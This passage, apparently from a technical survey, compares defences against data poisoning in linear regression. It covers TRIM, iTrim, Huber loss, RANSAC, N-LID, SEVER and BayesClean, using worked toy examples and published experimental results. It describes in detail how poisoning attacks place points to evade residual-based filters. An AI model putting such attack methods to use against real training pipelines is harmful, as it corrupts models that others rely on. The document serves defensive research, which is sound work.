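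The bound holds, since the four kept clean points have an MSE of 0.26, below the limit of 0.5. But the four discarded clean points have an MSE of 4.98, which brings the overall clean MSE to 2.62, compared with 2.25 for RANSAC and 1.65 for undefended least squares. A better search algorithm cannot prevent this, because the wrong line has the lowest trimmed loss. This attack needed a poisoning rate of one third, well above the 20% that Jagielski and colleagues consider, but the bound's logic is the same at any poisoning rate.

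The bound also does not apply to local minima, and TRIM is guaranteed to find only a local minimum. In the failed run on Case B, the six clean points that TRIM kept have an MSE of 4.42, thirteen times the limit.

### How many points to discard

TRIM needs to know p, the number of poisoned points. Müller and colleagues object that the original tests used the true value. They poisoned three datasets with 4 poisoned points per 100 clean ones (3.8% of the total) and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10 per 100. The prediction error was lowest when the guess was right. Guessing too low left poisoned points in the data, and guessing too high removed genuine points that carried useful information.

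The two mistakes can have very different costs. The table shows the best possible trimmed fit to Case B for each number of points kept:

| Points kept | Trimmed loss | Clean MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.50 | 7.51 |
| 9 | 5.28 | 8.08 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Discarding one point too few is worse than no defence, because the fit keeps both bad points and drops (8,7.5). Discarding two too many raises the clean MSE only to 0.46. Wen and colleagues likewise recommend assuming a high poisoning rate. With a true rate of 20%, Proda's reported MSE on the house-price data was 0.075 when they assumed 10% and 0.005 when they assumed 20%.

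A further step can undo much of the harm from discarding too many points. Hubert and colleagues describe how FAST-LTS estimates the noise scale from the kept points' residuals, correcting for the large residuals that were discarded. It then restores every point within 2.24 times that scale of the fitted line and refits by least squares.

If the defender keeps six points in Case B, the trimmed fit is y = −0.9 + 1.2x, which leaves out the clean points at x = 1 and x = 8. With the standard correction for large samples, the noise scale is 0.79 and the cut-off is 1.8. Both omitted clean points are 1.2 from the line, so the defender restores them, but the bad points are 23.1 away and remain excluded. The refit gives y = x again. TRIM as published doesn't include this step of restoring points and refitting. The step helps less when poisoned points lie within the cut-off, because it restores them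 too.

### iTrim: looking for the kink

Müller and colleagues try to estimate what share of the points to discard from the training loss, because they assume the defender has no clean validation set on which to compare different shares. Discarding more points reduces the loss sharply while poisoned points with large residuals remain, but only slightly once those are gone and genuine points are being discarded. A plot of the loss against the share discarded therefore has a kink at the right share, like the one between eight and seven points in the table.

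Their method, iTrim, works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum ratio of poisoned to clean points, and divide the range from zero to that maximum into equal steps.
2. Run TRIM for each ratio and record the training loss.
3. Select the first ratio at which the loss differs from the previous one by less than a threshold t.
4. Run TRIM again with that ratio.

They scale all features and responses to between 0 and 1 and set the threshold t to 0.001. They found that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 gave comparable results on their data. The threshold depends on this scaling because it is a difference in squared error.

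In Case B, scaling the responses divides the losses in the table by 56. Going from ten points to nine reduces the scaled loss by 0.022, going to eight reduces it by a further 0.089, and going to seven by only 0.0005. With t = 0.001, iTrim selects seven points, one fewer than ideal, because it stops only after a removal that lowers the loss by less than t. The same rule makes it discard some points even from clean data. With t = 0.05, it would stop at nine points and keep both bad ones, since removing one member of a masked pair barely lowers the loss.

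Müller and colleagues tested iTrim on 26 datasets with seven kinds of regression model, including neural networks. Their attack copied the features of real records and moved the response to the opposite end of its range. It added up to 10 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, or 9% of the training set. They gave ordinary TRIM a fixed guess of 14 poisoned points per 100 clean ones and set iTrim's maximum to the same figure. iTrim had lower prediction error on average, especially when the true amount of poisoning was far below the guess.

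On the warfarin data, 2% poisoning raised the median of the seven models' average absolute errors from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. A run took 1.6 minutes on average. The kink was easy to see because these poisoned points had very large residuals. Poisoned points close to the correct line would not produce one.

iTrim also depends on TRIM finding a good subset for every ratio it tries. If each run on Case B starts from the fit to all ten points, the loss goes from 6.50 to 5.28, 3.41 and 1.76 as the number of kept points falls from ten to seven. The decline is steady, with no kink at eight, because every run keeps both bad points and discards genuine ones instead. The defender therefore needs several small random starts at each ratio, and should compare only the lowest losses.

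## What the published comparisons measured, and why they disagree

Published tests of these defences contradict one another. In one test, Huber regression more than tripled the error that an attack had caused, while in another it prevented almost all of the damage. TRIM kept the error within 1% of its level without poisoning in the paper that introduced it, but a later study found that it could do worse than no defence. The studies used different attacks, data and amounts of poisoning, and a programming flaw affected the first TRIM results.

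### Where the attacks place their points

Most of the results come from tests with three attacks. Jagielski and colleagues introduced an optimised attack and a faster one called StatP, and Müller and colleagues introduced Flip. All three keep the poisoned values within an allowed range. Both papers scale features and responses to between 0 and 1.

The optimised attack starts from copies of randomly chosen genuine records. It replaces each response y with 1 − y ("inverse flipping") or with whichever of 0 and 1 is further from y ("boundary flipping"). It then adjusts one point at a time, moving its features, and usually its response, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and refits the model. Raising the response generally helps the attacker where the poisoned line already lies above the clean line, and lowering it helps where the poisoned line lies below. Each step therefore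 pushes the fit further in the direction it has already moved, and the points tend to end up near the edges of the allowed range.

Jagielski and colleagues tried several versions of this attack and kept the most damaging one for each dataset and model. For the lasso on house prices with 20% poisoning, the MSE ranged from 0.052 to 0.369 depending on the version.

StatP draws points from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, without optimising them, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then queries the model for its prediction at each point and sets the response to the end of the range opposite the prediction. On the house-price data, StatP took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the optimised attack on ridge regression, and it usually did somewhat less damage.

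Flip does not need access to the model. The attacker takes records similar to the training data, picks those whose responses are closest to either end of the range, and moves each response to the other end, leaving the features unchanged. In the warfarin data, the record of a patient who needs a very low dose would keep the same patient characteristics but list the highest allowed dose.

Weerasinghe and colleagues use "BFlip" and "IFlip" for the optimised attack when it starts from boundary or inverse flipping. Both names are easy to confuse with Flip, but these attacks also move the features, which Flip does not.

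In the running example, features range from 1 to 8 and responses from 1.5 to 7.5. Flip could copy (1,1.5) and (8,7.5) and change the copies' responses to give (1,7.5) and (8,1.5). Least squares on all ten points gives y = 3.08 + 0.32x, with a clean MSE of 2.71. Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives y = 0.75 + 0.83x, with a clean MSE of 0.40. RANSAC with the same threshold and TRIM both recover y = x.

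With only one feature, StatP could choose the same two points, because genuine records also have values at the ends of the range. With many features, the two attacks differ. If 100 features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, genuine records lie about 2.9 units from the centre of the range, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A StatP point, with every feature at 0 or 1, lies 5 units from the centre, far beyond any genuine record. A Flip point lies among the genuine records because it has the features of one.

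The contrast is less extreme on real data. The house-price data have 81 features, which become about 275 after each category gets its own yes/no column. StatP points have 0 or 1 in those columns, as genuine records do, so only their numerical features make them unusual.

### Whether the poisoned points are inliers

Jagielski and colleagues say Huber loss, RANSAC and RONI failed because the poisoned points were "inliers". The points fit that description only if a defender looks at each variable separately.

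The values look less ordinary when considered together, because StatP's rounding changes the covariance of the features. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding triples the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Müller and colleagues describe the result as a few isolated clusters at the extremes.

They also found that StatP hardly affected a neural network, whose MSE rose from 0.051 to 0.055 with about 9% poisoning. Their explanation is that genuine records rarely have features at the extremes, so a flexible model can fit the poisoned points there without changing its predictions elsewhere, which a linear model cannot do. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also state that defences which reject extreme values can detect the 2018 attacks.

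TRIM's success in the 2018 tests also suggests that most of the poisoned points were far from the correct line. TRIM keeps the points with the smallest residuals, and in those tests it started from the clean data. If many poisoned points had been closer to the correct line than clean ones, TRIM would have replaced those clean points with poisoned ones.

The optimised and StatP points therefore resemble bad leverage points more than they resemble low-residual poison such as the copies in Case C. A defence that stops the optimised and StatP points may still fail against poisoned points close to the correct line.

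### The 2018 comparison

Jagielski and colleagues used three datasets: warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each, split them equally into training, validation and test sets, and averaged the results over five runs. Poisoning rates ranged from 4% to 20%.

At 20% poisoning, the optimised attack changed the median patient's predicted warfarin dose by 151% with ridge regression and 139% with the lasso. It had less effect on the loan data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this was because those data do not follow a linear pattern well, so the error was already high before the attack.

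They tested the defences against the most damaging optimised attack for each dataset and model. For Huber regression, they tried thresholds of 1.1, 1.25, 1.35, 1.5 and 2 noise units and kept the best. They also tried five sample sizes for RANSAC and five base sizes for RONI. TRIM had no settings to tune, but they gave it the number of poisoned points.

The table shows their results for ridge regression on house prices. A relative error of 1 means the model predicts as well as one trained on clean data. The running times are averages for the same dataset.

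| Defence | Test MSE relative to the clean model | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | – |
| Huber | 198 | 7.86 |
| RONI | 71 | 15.69 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 | 0.33 |
| TRIM | within 1% of 1 | 0.02 |

With Huber loss, the error was 3.28 times worse than with no defence, and with RONI it was 18% worse. With RANSAC, it was 4.66 times the clean error, but 92% lower than with no defence. TRIM's error was within 1% of the clean error for ridge regression and the lasso on all three datasets, except in one case where it was 6.4% lower. The paper also reports that TRIM's error was 1,295 times lower than Huber's in the most extreme result from all the tests.

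They also tested a method that selects influential features using a calculation designed to resist outliers. In the worst case, its error was 63,087 times that of the undefended model. The method assumes that the features are uncorrelated, but in these datasets they were correlated.

### The order of the rows

TRIM is supposed to start from a random subset of the training data. When Weerasinghe and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance, they examined the published code and found that it started from the first n rows, where n is the number of clean points. The code had added the poisoned rows at the end, so TRIM started from exactly the clean data.

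TRIM therefore began with the answer it was supposed to find. In Case B, the clean data were the only starting subset from which TRIM reached the correct line. The 2018 results show that TRIM stayed close to a good fit once it had one, but not that it could find one by itself. The flaw may also have reduced TRIM's running time, since a search that starts near its final answer usually needs fewer rounds.

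Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM. They tested TRIM, Huber regression and RANSAC against two versions of the optimised attack on five datasets, with poisoning rates of up to 20%. The datasets included the house-price and loan data from 2018 and the OMNeT data, from a simulation in which radio receivers estimate how likely each transmitter is to be a "rogue agent".

In the radio simulation, at a poisoning rate of 20% and without a defence, the boundary-flipping attack changed nearly half of the transmitters' risk scores by at least 10%, which could make a dangerous transmitter appear safe.

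The table shows how each defence changed the average MSE compared with undefended ridge regression, so a positive number means the defence increased the error. The first number in each cell is for boundary flipping and the second for inverse flipping. N-LID is a defence that Weerasinghe and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | Features | Huber | RANSAC | TRIM, shuffled rows | N-LID, likelihood weights | N-LID, convex weights |
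|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 274 | +100%, +47% | +53%, +62% | −38%, −70% | −87%, −84% | −67%, −68% |
| OMNeT | 111 | +29%, +7% | +20%, +62% | +32%, +7% | −21%, −29% | 0%, −4% |
| Loan | 88 | +22%, +24% | +33%, +23% | −2%, −1% | −8%, −5% | −12%, −9% |
| Grid | 12 | −7%, −2% | −6%, −1% | −7%, −1% | −4%, −1% | −3%, 0% |
| Machine | 6 | −36%, −40% | −70%, −83% | −86%, −62% | −81%, −72% | −76%, −77% |

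Huber regression and RANSAC did worse than using no defence on the three datasets with 88 or more features, but better on the two with 12 or fewer. With shuffled rows, TRIM still helped on four of the five datasets, but it fell far short of the near-perfect recovery reported in 2018. TRIM's error against boundary flipping on house prices was almost five times that of the best N-LID version. On the loan data, none of the defences reduced the error by more than about 12%, which fits the earlier finding that the attack did less damage there.

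Without poisoning, all the defences performed about as well as undefended ridge regression. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that these datasets contain so much redundant information that losing some genuine points makes little difference.

TRIM also lost its clear advantage in speed. On house prices, it took about 20 times as long as undefended ridge regression. N-LID with convex weights took 11 to 13 times as long, RANSAC took 36 to 40 times as long, and Huber regression took more than 120 times as long.

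### N-LID: judging a point by its neighbourhood

N-LID identifies suspect points by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the number of dimensions the data around a point seem to fill, rather than by their residuals. It estimates each point's LID and compares it with the estimates for the point's neighbours.

For a point whose k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to rₖ, the largest of which is r_max, the estimate is

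LID = −1 / average of log(rᵢ/r_max)

In a space with more dimensions, more of a point's neighbours are nearly as far away as the farthest one, and the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is higher. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID estimate of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. N-LID is the average LID of a point's neighbours divided by the point's own LID. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that poisoned points tended to have higher N-LID values than clean ones. In one example from their paper, a poisoned point had an N-LID of 2.89.

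The defence gives suspicious points less weight and then fits a weighted ridge regression. The version with convex weights rescales the N-LID values to a score v between 0 and 1, then gives each point a weight of 1 − √(2v − v²). A point with a score of only 0.1 loses 44% of its weight, and many genuine points lose influence too. The other version bases its weights on how much more likely a point's N-LID value is among clean points than among poisoned ones. To calculate this, the defender needs to know how N-LID is distributed in both groups, for example from a simulated attack.

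N-LID does not require the defender to guess the poisoning rate, at least with convex weights, but it brought little improvement on the Grid data. Weerasinghe and colleagues explain that with few features, the LID estimates for clean and poisoned points can overlap heavily.

They tested N-LID only on attacks that move the features. They justify the method by arguing that moving a point's features takes it away from the genuine data. Flip doesn't move the features, so its points would probably be much harder to detect with N-LID, although this is an inference from how the method works.

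### The warfarin test with genuine features

Müller and colleagues added 2% Flip points to the warfarin data, about as many as the average contributor supplied, and trained seven kinds of model. The table shows the mean absolute error for four of them and the change in the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct dose.

| Model | Error on clean data | Error with 2% Flip points | Change in acceptable doses |
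|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | −22% |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | −22% |
| Huber | 8.40 | 8.46 | +1% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | −14% |

Against this attack, Huber regression lost almost no accuracy. Its error with the poisoned points still in the data was slightly lower than the 8.51 that ridge regression achieved after iTrim had filtered them out.

The same pattern appeared across 26 datasets. Adding four Flip points per 100 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 3.8%, roughly doubled the MSE of most models. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which both use a loss that grows only linearly for large residuals.

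Müller and colleagues also shuffled the rows after adding the poison, so their TRIM results do not have the 2018 flaw. TRIM was still effective against Flip. This makes sense because Flip points have ordinary features and very large residuals, so they are easier to find than bad leverage points when TRIM starts from a contaminated subset.

### Later comparisons

Wen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper, retested TRIM at poisoning rates of 4% to 20% and found that it worked well. Like their Proda results, this adds only limited support, because they used few features and measured error only on the points that the defence kept.

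Their new attack, Nopt, has a similar measurement problem. It chooses points to increase the loss on the whole training set, including the poisoned points, and by this measure it produced up to four times the MSE of the 2018 attack. But a poisoned point with a large residual increases the training error even if it barely affects predictions for genuine cases, so the comparison does not show how much more harm Nopt does.

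The January 2026 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues is broader than the 2018 tests but does not replicate them. It covers Huber regression, TRIM and SEVER (a filter that removes points with an unusual effect on the model's gradients). The study used four datasets with 13 to 88 features and poisoning rates of up to 45%. Huber regression performed poorly on three of the four datasets. Even when the attacker did not try to avoid detection, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, such as below 15%, and did harm at higher ones.

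### Which explanations have support

The Huber results most likely conflict because the attacks poison different parts of the data. Flip leaves the features genuine, which is close to the setting where Huber regression has a theoretical guarantee. The 2018 attacks also push the features to extremes, where Huber loss offers little protection.

The poisoning rate also differed, at 2% in the warfarin test and up to 20% in 2018. The extra MSE can grow with the square of this rate, so ten times as much poison can add about a hundred times as much error. But Huber regression also withstood Flip at rates of up to 9% on the 26 datasets, so the low rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of these studies' main results include a test of Huber regression against both attacks on the same records at the same rate, so the role of position remains an inference.

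The number of features has a clearer effect on RANSAC, because with more features each sample needs more points, and every added point lowers the chance that the sample is clean. For Huber regression, Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that noise in many dimensions may hide the poisoned points, but they did not test this.

Another possible explanation is that a model with many coefficients can fit individual points too closely. In least squares, the leverages add up to at most the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is at most the number of coefficients divided by the number of points. At 20% poisoning, this limit is 0.26 for the house-price data, 0.18 for OMNeT, 0.08 for loans, 0.04 for Machine and 0.01 for Grid. Huber regression failed on the three datasets with the highest limits. High leverage would let poisoned points escape clipping, as in Case B.

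The 2026 results also suggest that the number of features matters less than the number of points per coefficient. Huber regression did poorly on a dataset with 13 features and 253 training points, and better on one with 16 features and 9,868 points. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so a proper test would vary the number of features or records within a single dataset.

Tuning may explain why RANSAC reduced the error by 92% on house prices in the 2018 study but increased it by more than half in the 2020 study. Jagielski and colleagues chose the sample size that gave the lowest error and tried samples as small as 25 points. Weerasinghe and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation on clean data. Larger samples give more accurate fits on clean data, so cross-validation would favour them. Once the data were poisoned, almost every large sample would contain bad points. This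 is also an inference, since neither study compared the two ways of tuning.

The different starting subset is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement over TRIM. The published code shows that the 2018 tests started from clean data, and TRIM did much worse in the study that shuffled the rows. But the two studies also used different training sets and averaged their results differently. Running the 2018 experiment with and without shuffling would show how much of the gap came from the clean start.

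Müller and colleagues tested how knowing the poisoning rate affects the defense, and found that TRIM's error was lowest when the defender guessed the rate correctly. Knowledge of the rate probably does not explain the gap between the 2018 and 2020 results, because TRIM takes the number of clean points as an input and presumably received the correct number both times.

The choice of rejection rate may explain part of the poor performance in the 2026 study. The researchers set every defence that needs a rejection rate to reject 40% of the data, whatever the true poisoning rate was. When little of the data was poisoned, these defences discarded many genuine points. When 45% was poisoned, even a filter that rejected only poisoned points would have kept some, and they would have made up one in twelve of the remaining points.

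## When poisoned points have small residuals

Most attacks in the published comparisons put their points far from the correct line. In Case C, the two poisoned points are copies of the genuine point (8,7.5), so they lie half a unit from y = x, as every clean point does. By themselves, the copies raise the clean MSE only from 0.25 to 0.27. This small effect is what Jagielski and colleagues expected, since they argued that any poisoned points TRIM keeps are close to the genuine data and do little to poison the model. But a defence that selects points by their residuals may discard genuine points instead, and this can do more damage than the attack.

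### What trimming does in Case C

Suppose the defender correctly sets TRIM to keep eight of the ten points. The least-squares line through all ten is y = 0.136 + 0.955x. The poisoned copies are 0.27 from this line, while the genuine points at x = 6 and x = 7 have the two largest residuals, 0.64 and 0.68. TRIM drops those two and refits, which gives y = 0.157 + 0.916x. The copies are now only 0.01 from the line and the dropped points are 0.84 and 0.93 away, so TRIM keeps the same eight points in the next round and stops. The final line's clean MSE is 0.33.

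With TRIM, two copies of (8,7.5) are enough to bring the clean MSE to 0.334. Without a defence, even an unlimited number of copies could not do this much damage. They would force the line through that point, and the best line through it, y = 0.3 + 0.9x, has a clean MSE of 0.325.

A better starting subset does not help, because the wrong subset has the lowest trimmed loss of all 45 possible subsets: 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the clean subset. FAST-LTS's final step helps by restoring points near the fitted line. Its cut-off here would be about 1.3, so it would restore both dropped points. But it would also keep the copies, which would produce the undefended least-squares fit.

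The bound on the trimmed loss still holds: it guarantees an MSE of at most 0.33 on at least six of the eight clean points, and the six that TRIM keeps have an MSE of 0.18. The bound does not cover the two clean points that TRIM drops, which have an MSE of 0.79. The undefended line also meets the guarantee, with an MSE of 0.27 on all eight clean points, so the bound cannot show that trimming was better than doing nothing.

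### When clean points look worse than poisoned ones

A simple calculation shows when sorting by residual stops working. Suppose the poisoned points have average features and all lie a distance r above the correct line. At a poisoning rate ρ, they raise the fitted line by ρr, which leaves each of them (1 − ρ)r above it. A clean point has a larger residual than that if it lies more than r above the correct line or more than (1 − 2ρ)r below it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the share of clean points that look worse than the poisoned ones is:

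| Distance of poisoned points from the correct line | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10σ | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 3σ | 1% | 4% | 28% |
| σ | 37% | 43% | 58% |

A residual-based filter works well at low poisoning rates and badly at high ones when the poisoned points are at a distance of 3σ. At a distance of σ, it fails at all three rates.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found a similar breaking point in a simulated dataset with one feature. Even when given the true number of poisoned points, TRIM began to miss some at a poisoning rate of about 24%. In another simulation, the only limit on the attack was how extreme the poisoned values could be. TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and fitted a line further from the correct one than regression with no defence did.

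### SEVER: looking for points that pull together

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed a filter that considers the direction in which each point pulls the fit as well as the strength of the pull. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Fit the model.
2. Compute each point's gradient, which for linear regression is its residual multiplied by its features, and subtract the average gradient.
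3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the squared length of its gradient along that direction.
5. Remove a fixed share of points with the highest scores, and repeat from step 1 a set number of times.

The method relies on the fact that poisoned points can move a fit substantially only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions.

The researchers tested SEVER on drug-discovery data with 410 features, using an attack that pushes all the coefficients towards zero. The test MSE was 1.23 on uncorrupted data. At a poisoning rate of 9%, it was 1.42 with SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives. Most of the simpler filters did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly removed genuine points. SEVER's error remained fairly small even under an attack tuned against it.

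SEVER can thus find poisoned points that have small residuals because they pulled the fit towards themselves. Poisoned points close to the correct line are harder to find, because a point with a small residual also has a small gradient unless its features are extreme. If SEVER removes two points in Case C, it drops the genuine ones at x = 6 and x = 7 and ends with the same line as TRIM. If the defender first subtracts the feature's average from each of its values, SEVER drops the genuine points at x = 1 and x = 2 instead.

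SEVER's guarantee is weak for regression. It bounds the error in the coefficients at order √ε, where ε is the contaminated share of the data, so cutting contamination to a quarter only halves the bound. The theorem also requires a number of points proportional to d⁵/ε², where d is the number of features. With 13 features and 10% contamination, that is about 37 million points times an unspecified constant. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues add that SEVER assumes the gradients of genuine data do not vary too much in any direction, whereas real data often vary a lot in a few directions.

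### An attack that trades damage for stealth

The January 2026 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues is the main test of these defences against poisoned points close to the correct line. Their attack gives a weight of α to damage, measured as the error of an undefended model, and 1 − α to avoiding detection. The detectability penalty is lowest when the points lie near a line one residual standard deviation above or below the correct one, which is well within the ordinary scatter.

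At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. At α = 0.3, the attack is stealthy but still does some harm, and at α = 0.1, the attacker mainly prioritises stealth. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. In the experiments, each poisoned point replaces a genuine one, so at the highest poisoning rate of 45%, 55% of the genuine data remain.

The four datasets cover loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The researchers attacked linear models on all four, and small neural networks on the loan and heart-disease data. They averaged the results over ten random splits.

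They measured each defence by its defence gain, the percentage by which it reduces the test error:

defence gain = 100 × (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence

A negative gain means the defence made the model worse. Measured by clean MSE, Huber loss with a threshold of 1 has a gain of 93% in Case A and −12% in Case B, while TRIM has a gain of −26% in Case C. Although the percentage loss is larger in Case C, the MSE rises by only 0.07 there, compared with 0.89 in Case B, because the undefended error was much smaller.

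### Results for TRIM, Huber and SEVER

At α = 1, some defences did harm above a poisoning rate of about 15%. Huber regression did poorly at every setting except on the appliance data.

At α = 0.3, the defences gave little protection overall. TRIM and SEVER again generally did better at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones.

At α = 0.1, most defences had a negative gain, meaning the defender would have done better training on the poisoned data with no defence. The undefended error was also lower than at the other settings because the attack did less damage.

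The neural networks gave similar results. Most defences were inadequate once the attack took detectability into account, and on the loan data the defences performed worse overall than they did with linear models. The undefended networks also had larger errors than the undefended linear models.

The study did not test RANSAC or RONI. In Case C, RANSAC returned the undefended fit and RONI could not distinguish the copies from genuine points, but one small example does not show how either method would perform on the study's datasets.

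Part of the harm may come from the fixed 40% rejection rate that the researchers set for TRIM and SEVER, because discarding so many genuine points can do more damage than a stealthy attack.

That cannot explain the Huber results, since Huber regression does not reject a fixed share of points. But the researchers trained the undefended linear models for only 30 to 70 steps, while Huber regression could run for up to 10,000. Stopping early keeps the coefficients small, much as a ridge penalty does, which may have given the undefended models an advantage. The study does not separate this effect from that of the Huber loss.

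### BayesClean: rejecting points by predictive variance

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence called BayesClean, which does not require a guess at the poisoning rate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which estimates how plausible different lines are instead of choosing a single one. For each training point, it computes an average prediction and a predictive variance:

predictive variance = noise variance + variance due to uncertainty about the line

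BayesClean accepts points within 0.5 predictive standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers also rejected the flagged points, which made 0.5 the effective cut-off. The paper's formula would reject a point that exactly matches a negative prediction, so they presumably meant a band around the prediction.

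The method estimates the noise from the training data. Poisoned points that do not follow the genuine pattern increase this estimate, which widens the band. A wider band keeps more genuine points when the line has moved away from them, but it can also keep more poisoned ones.

BayesClean was competitive with TRIM, SEVER and Proda at low poisoning rates and α = 1. When more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, it did better than most defences, including against stealthy attacks. Its gain was also more stable as the poisoning rate increased. On the neural networks, it was competitive in most cases, although negative gains were common among the defences.

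The comparison with Proda was not entirely fair. Proda needs groups with more points than there are features, and the datasets have between 13 and 88 features, but the experiments used random groups of only five points to save time.

BayesClean's fixed cut-off can also reject many clean points. With Gaussian noise and no poisoning, only about 38% of points lie within half a standard deviation of the line, so the method would reject about 62%, compared with the 40% that the other defences had to reject.

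It also fails in Case C. Half a predictive standard deviation at x = 8 is about 0.30, and the three points at (8, 7.5) are only 0.27 from the line, so the method would accept them. It would reject the other seven, leaving too little data to determine a line. With a cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations, it would keep all ten points and return roughly the undefended fit. Ten points are very few for this method, but the example shows that it too can keep poisoned points while rejecting genuine ones.

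More importantly, the researchers did not test BayesClean against an attacker who knows about it. They designed the attack against an undefended model and used the same attack on every defence. An attacker who knew the rule could try to keep the poisoned points inside the acceptance band. The results therefore show that BayesClean can resist an attacker who is avoiding detection in general, but not whether it can resist one who is trying to evade BayesClean specifically.

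### DUTI with a trusted set

DUTI, which looks for training errors that would explain a disagreement with trusted points, also did well in the study, except on the Boston house prices. The researchers gave it a trusted set about 3% as large as the training set:

| Dataset | Trusted points | Coefficients in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 101 | 89 |
| Heart disease | 48 | 29 |
| Boston house prices | 8 | 14 |
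| Appliances | 296 | 17 |

Boston is the only dataset with fewer trusted points than coefficients. Many linear models can therefore fit the trusted points exactly, and those points alone cannot determine which model is correct. This may explain the poor result, although the study did not test larger trusted sets on the Boston data.

Trusted points provide information that the residuals don't contain. Zhang and colleagues note that systematic errors are much harder to find than isolated ones because the data look self-consistent. But DUTI can flag genuine records by mistake if a trusted point lies where there are few training points, or if the model has fitted the noise too closely.

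### The price of staying close to the line

An attacker who stays close to the correct line has to add many more points. Suppose there are 800 clean points and the attacker wants to raise the line by 0.4, which would add 0.16 to the clean MSE. With points that have average features and lie a distance r above the correct line, this takes a poisoning rate of 0.4/r:

| Distance above the correct line | Poisoning rate needed | Poisoned points needed |
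|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 33 |
| 2 | 20% | 200 |
| 1 | 40% | 533 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3,200 |

The number of points needed rises faster than their distance from the line falls, because each added point also makes the dataset larger. Points 0.4 or less above the line could not cause this shift, however many were added.

If the noise in the clean points has a standard deviation of 0.5, a contributor with 20% of the data could raise an undefended line by only 0.1 by placing points one standard deviation above it. This would add 0.01 to an MSE of 0.25. An attacker who controls 40% of the sensors in a network could add 0.04. Stealthy poisoning is therefore a greater concern where one attacker can take over many similar devices than where many independent people supply the data.

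### An exception: when a new point changes the others

Poisoned points with small residuals can still do significant harm. For example, some databases use linear regression to predict a record's position in a sorted list from its key, such as an ID number. Adding a poisoned key moves every later record down by one place, so it also changes the responses of genuine points.

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives an example with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. Adding the key 12 raises the MSE over all keys from 0.13 to 0.30. The new key is third in the list, and the refitted line predicts a position of 3.00 for it, so the poisoned point has a residual of almost zero even though adding it more than doubled the error.

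In experiments by Sato and colleagues, adding about 4% poisoned keys increased the MSE by up to ten times. A larger error means a longer search around the predicted position, and heavier poisoning made lookups take up to 1.6 times as long. They argue that Huber regression and RANSAC would have difficulty handling the poisoned keys, which lie next to genuine keys and are not outliers.

They also show how to calculate an upper limit on the damage from a given number of added keys. In 3,000 test cases, the limit was on average 3% above the error caused by a simple attack that adds the most harmful key at each step, and never more than 25% above it. Without identifying the poisoned keys, a defender can use the limit to work out how many new keys an index can accept before its error might exceed a chosen level.

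### The error no method can avoid

Some error would remain even with a perfect algorithm and unlimited data. Suppose the correct line is either A or B, which are parallel and a vertical distance h apart. If the lines are close enough, an attacker can add one set of points to data from A and a different set to data from B so that both contaminated datasets follow the same distribution. No method can then tell which line is correct, and any estimate is wrong by at least h/2 in one of the two cases.

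Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, gives the general condition, which comes from *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015). The attacker can do this when the total variation distance between the two clean distributions is at most ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the contaminated share. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For parallel lines with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is 2Φ(h/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for h gives:

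| Contaminated share | Unavoidable error in the line's height, h/2 | Resulting increase in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07σ | 0.4% of the noise variance |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 2% |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 10% |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 94% |

The table gives worst-case figures, and a particular attack may do less damage. In Case C, the undefended fit has a clean MSE only 6% above the noise variance of 0.25, compared with 10% in the table. Any defence could therefore improve the fit only slightly, but a bad one could make it much worse.

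The poisoned points that make the two lines indistinguishable have small residuals. When contamination is small, they lie about 1.25σ from the correct line on average, and most are within 2.5σ. Points much further away would be easier to recognise.

For a linear model with d features and N training points, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) give the best possible error in the coefficients as order σ(√(d/N) + ε) when both features and responses may be contaminated. Huber regression nearly matches this when only the responses are bad, so bad features need not make the problem much harder in principle. But they do require a different method. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves that any convex loss, including Huber's, can have an error of at least order ε³σR, where R is the largest size of the features, so this lower bound grows as the features become more extreme.

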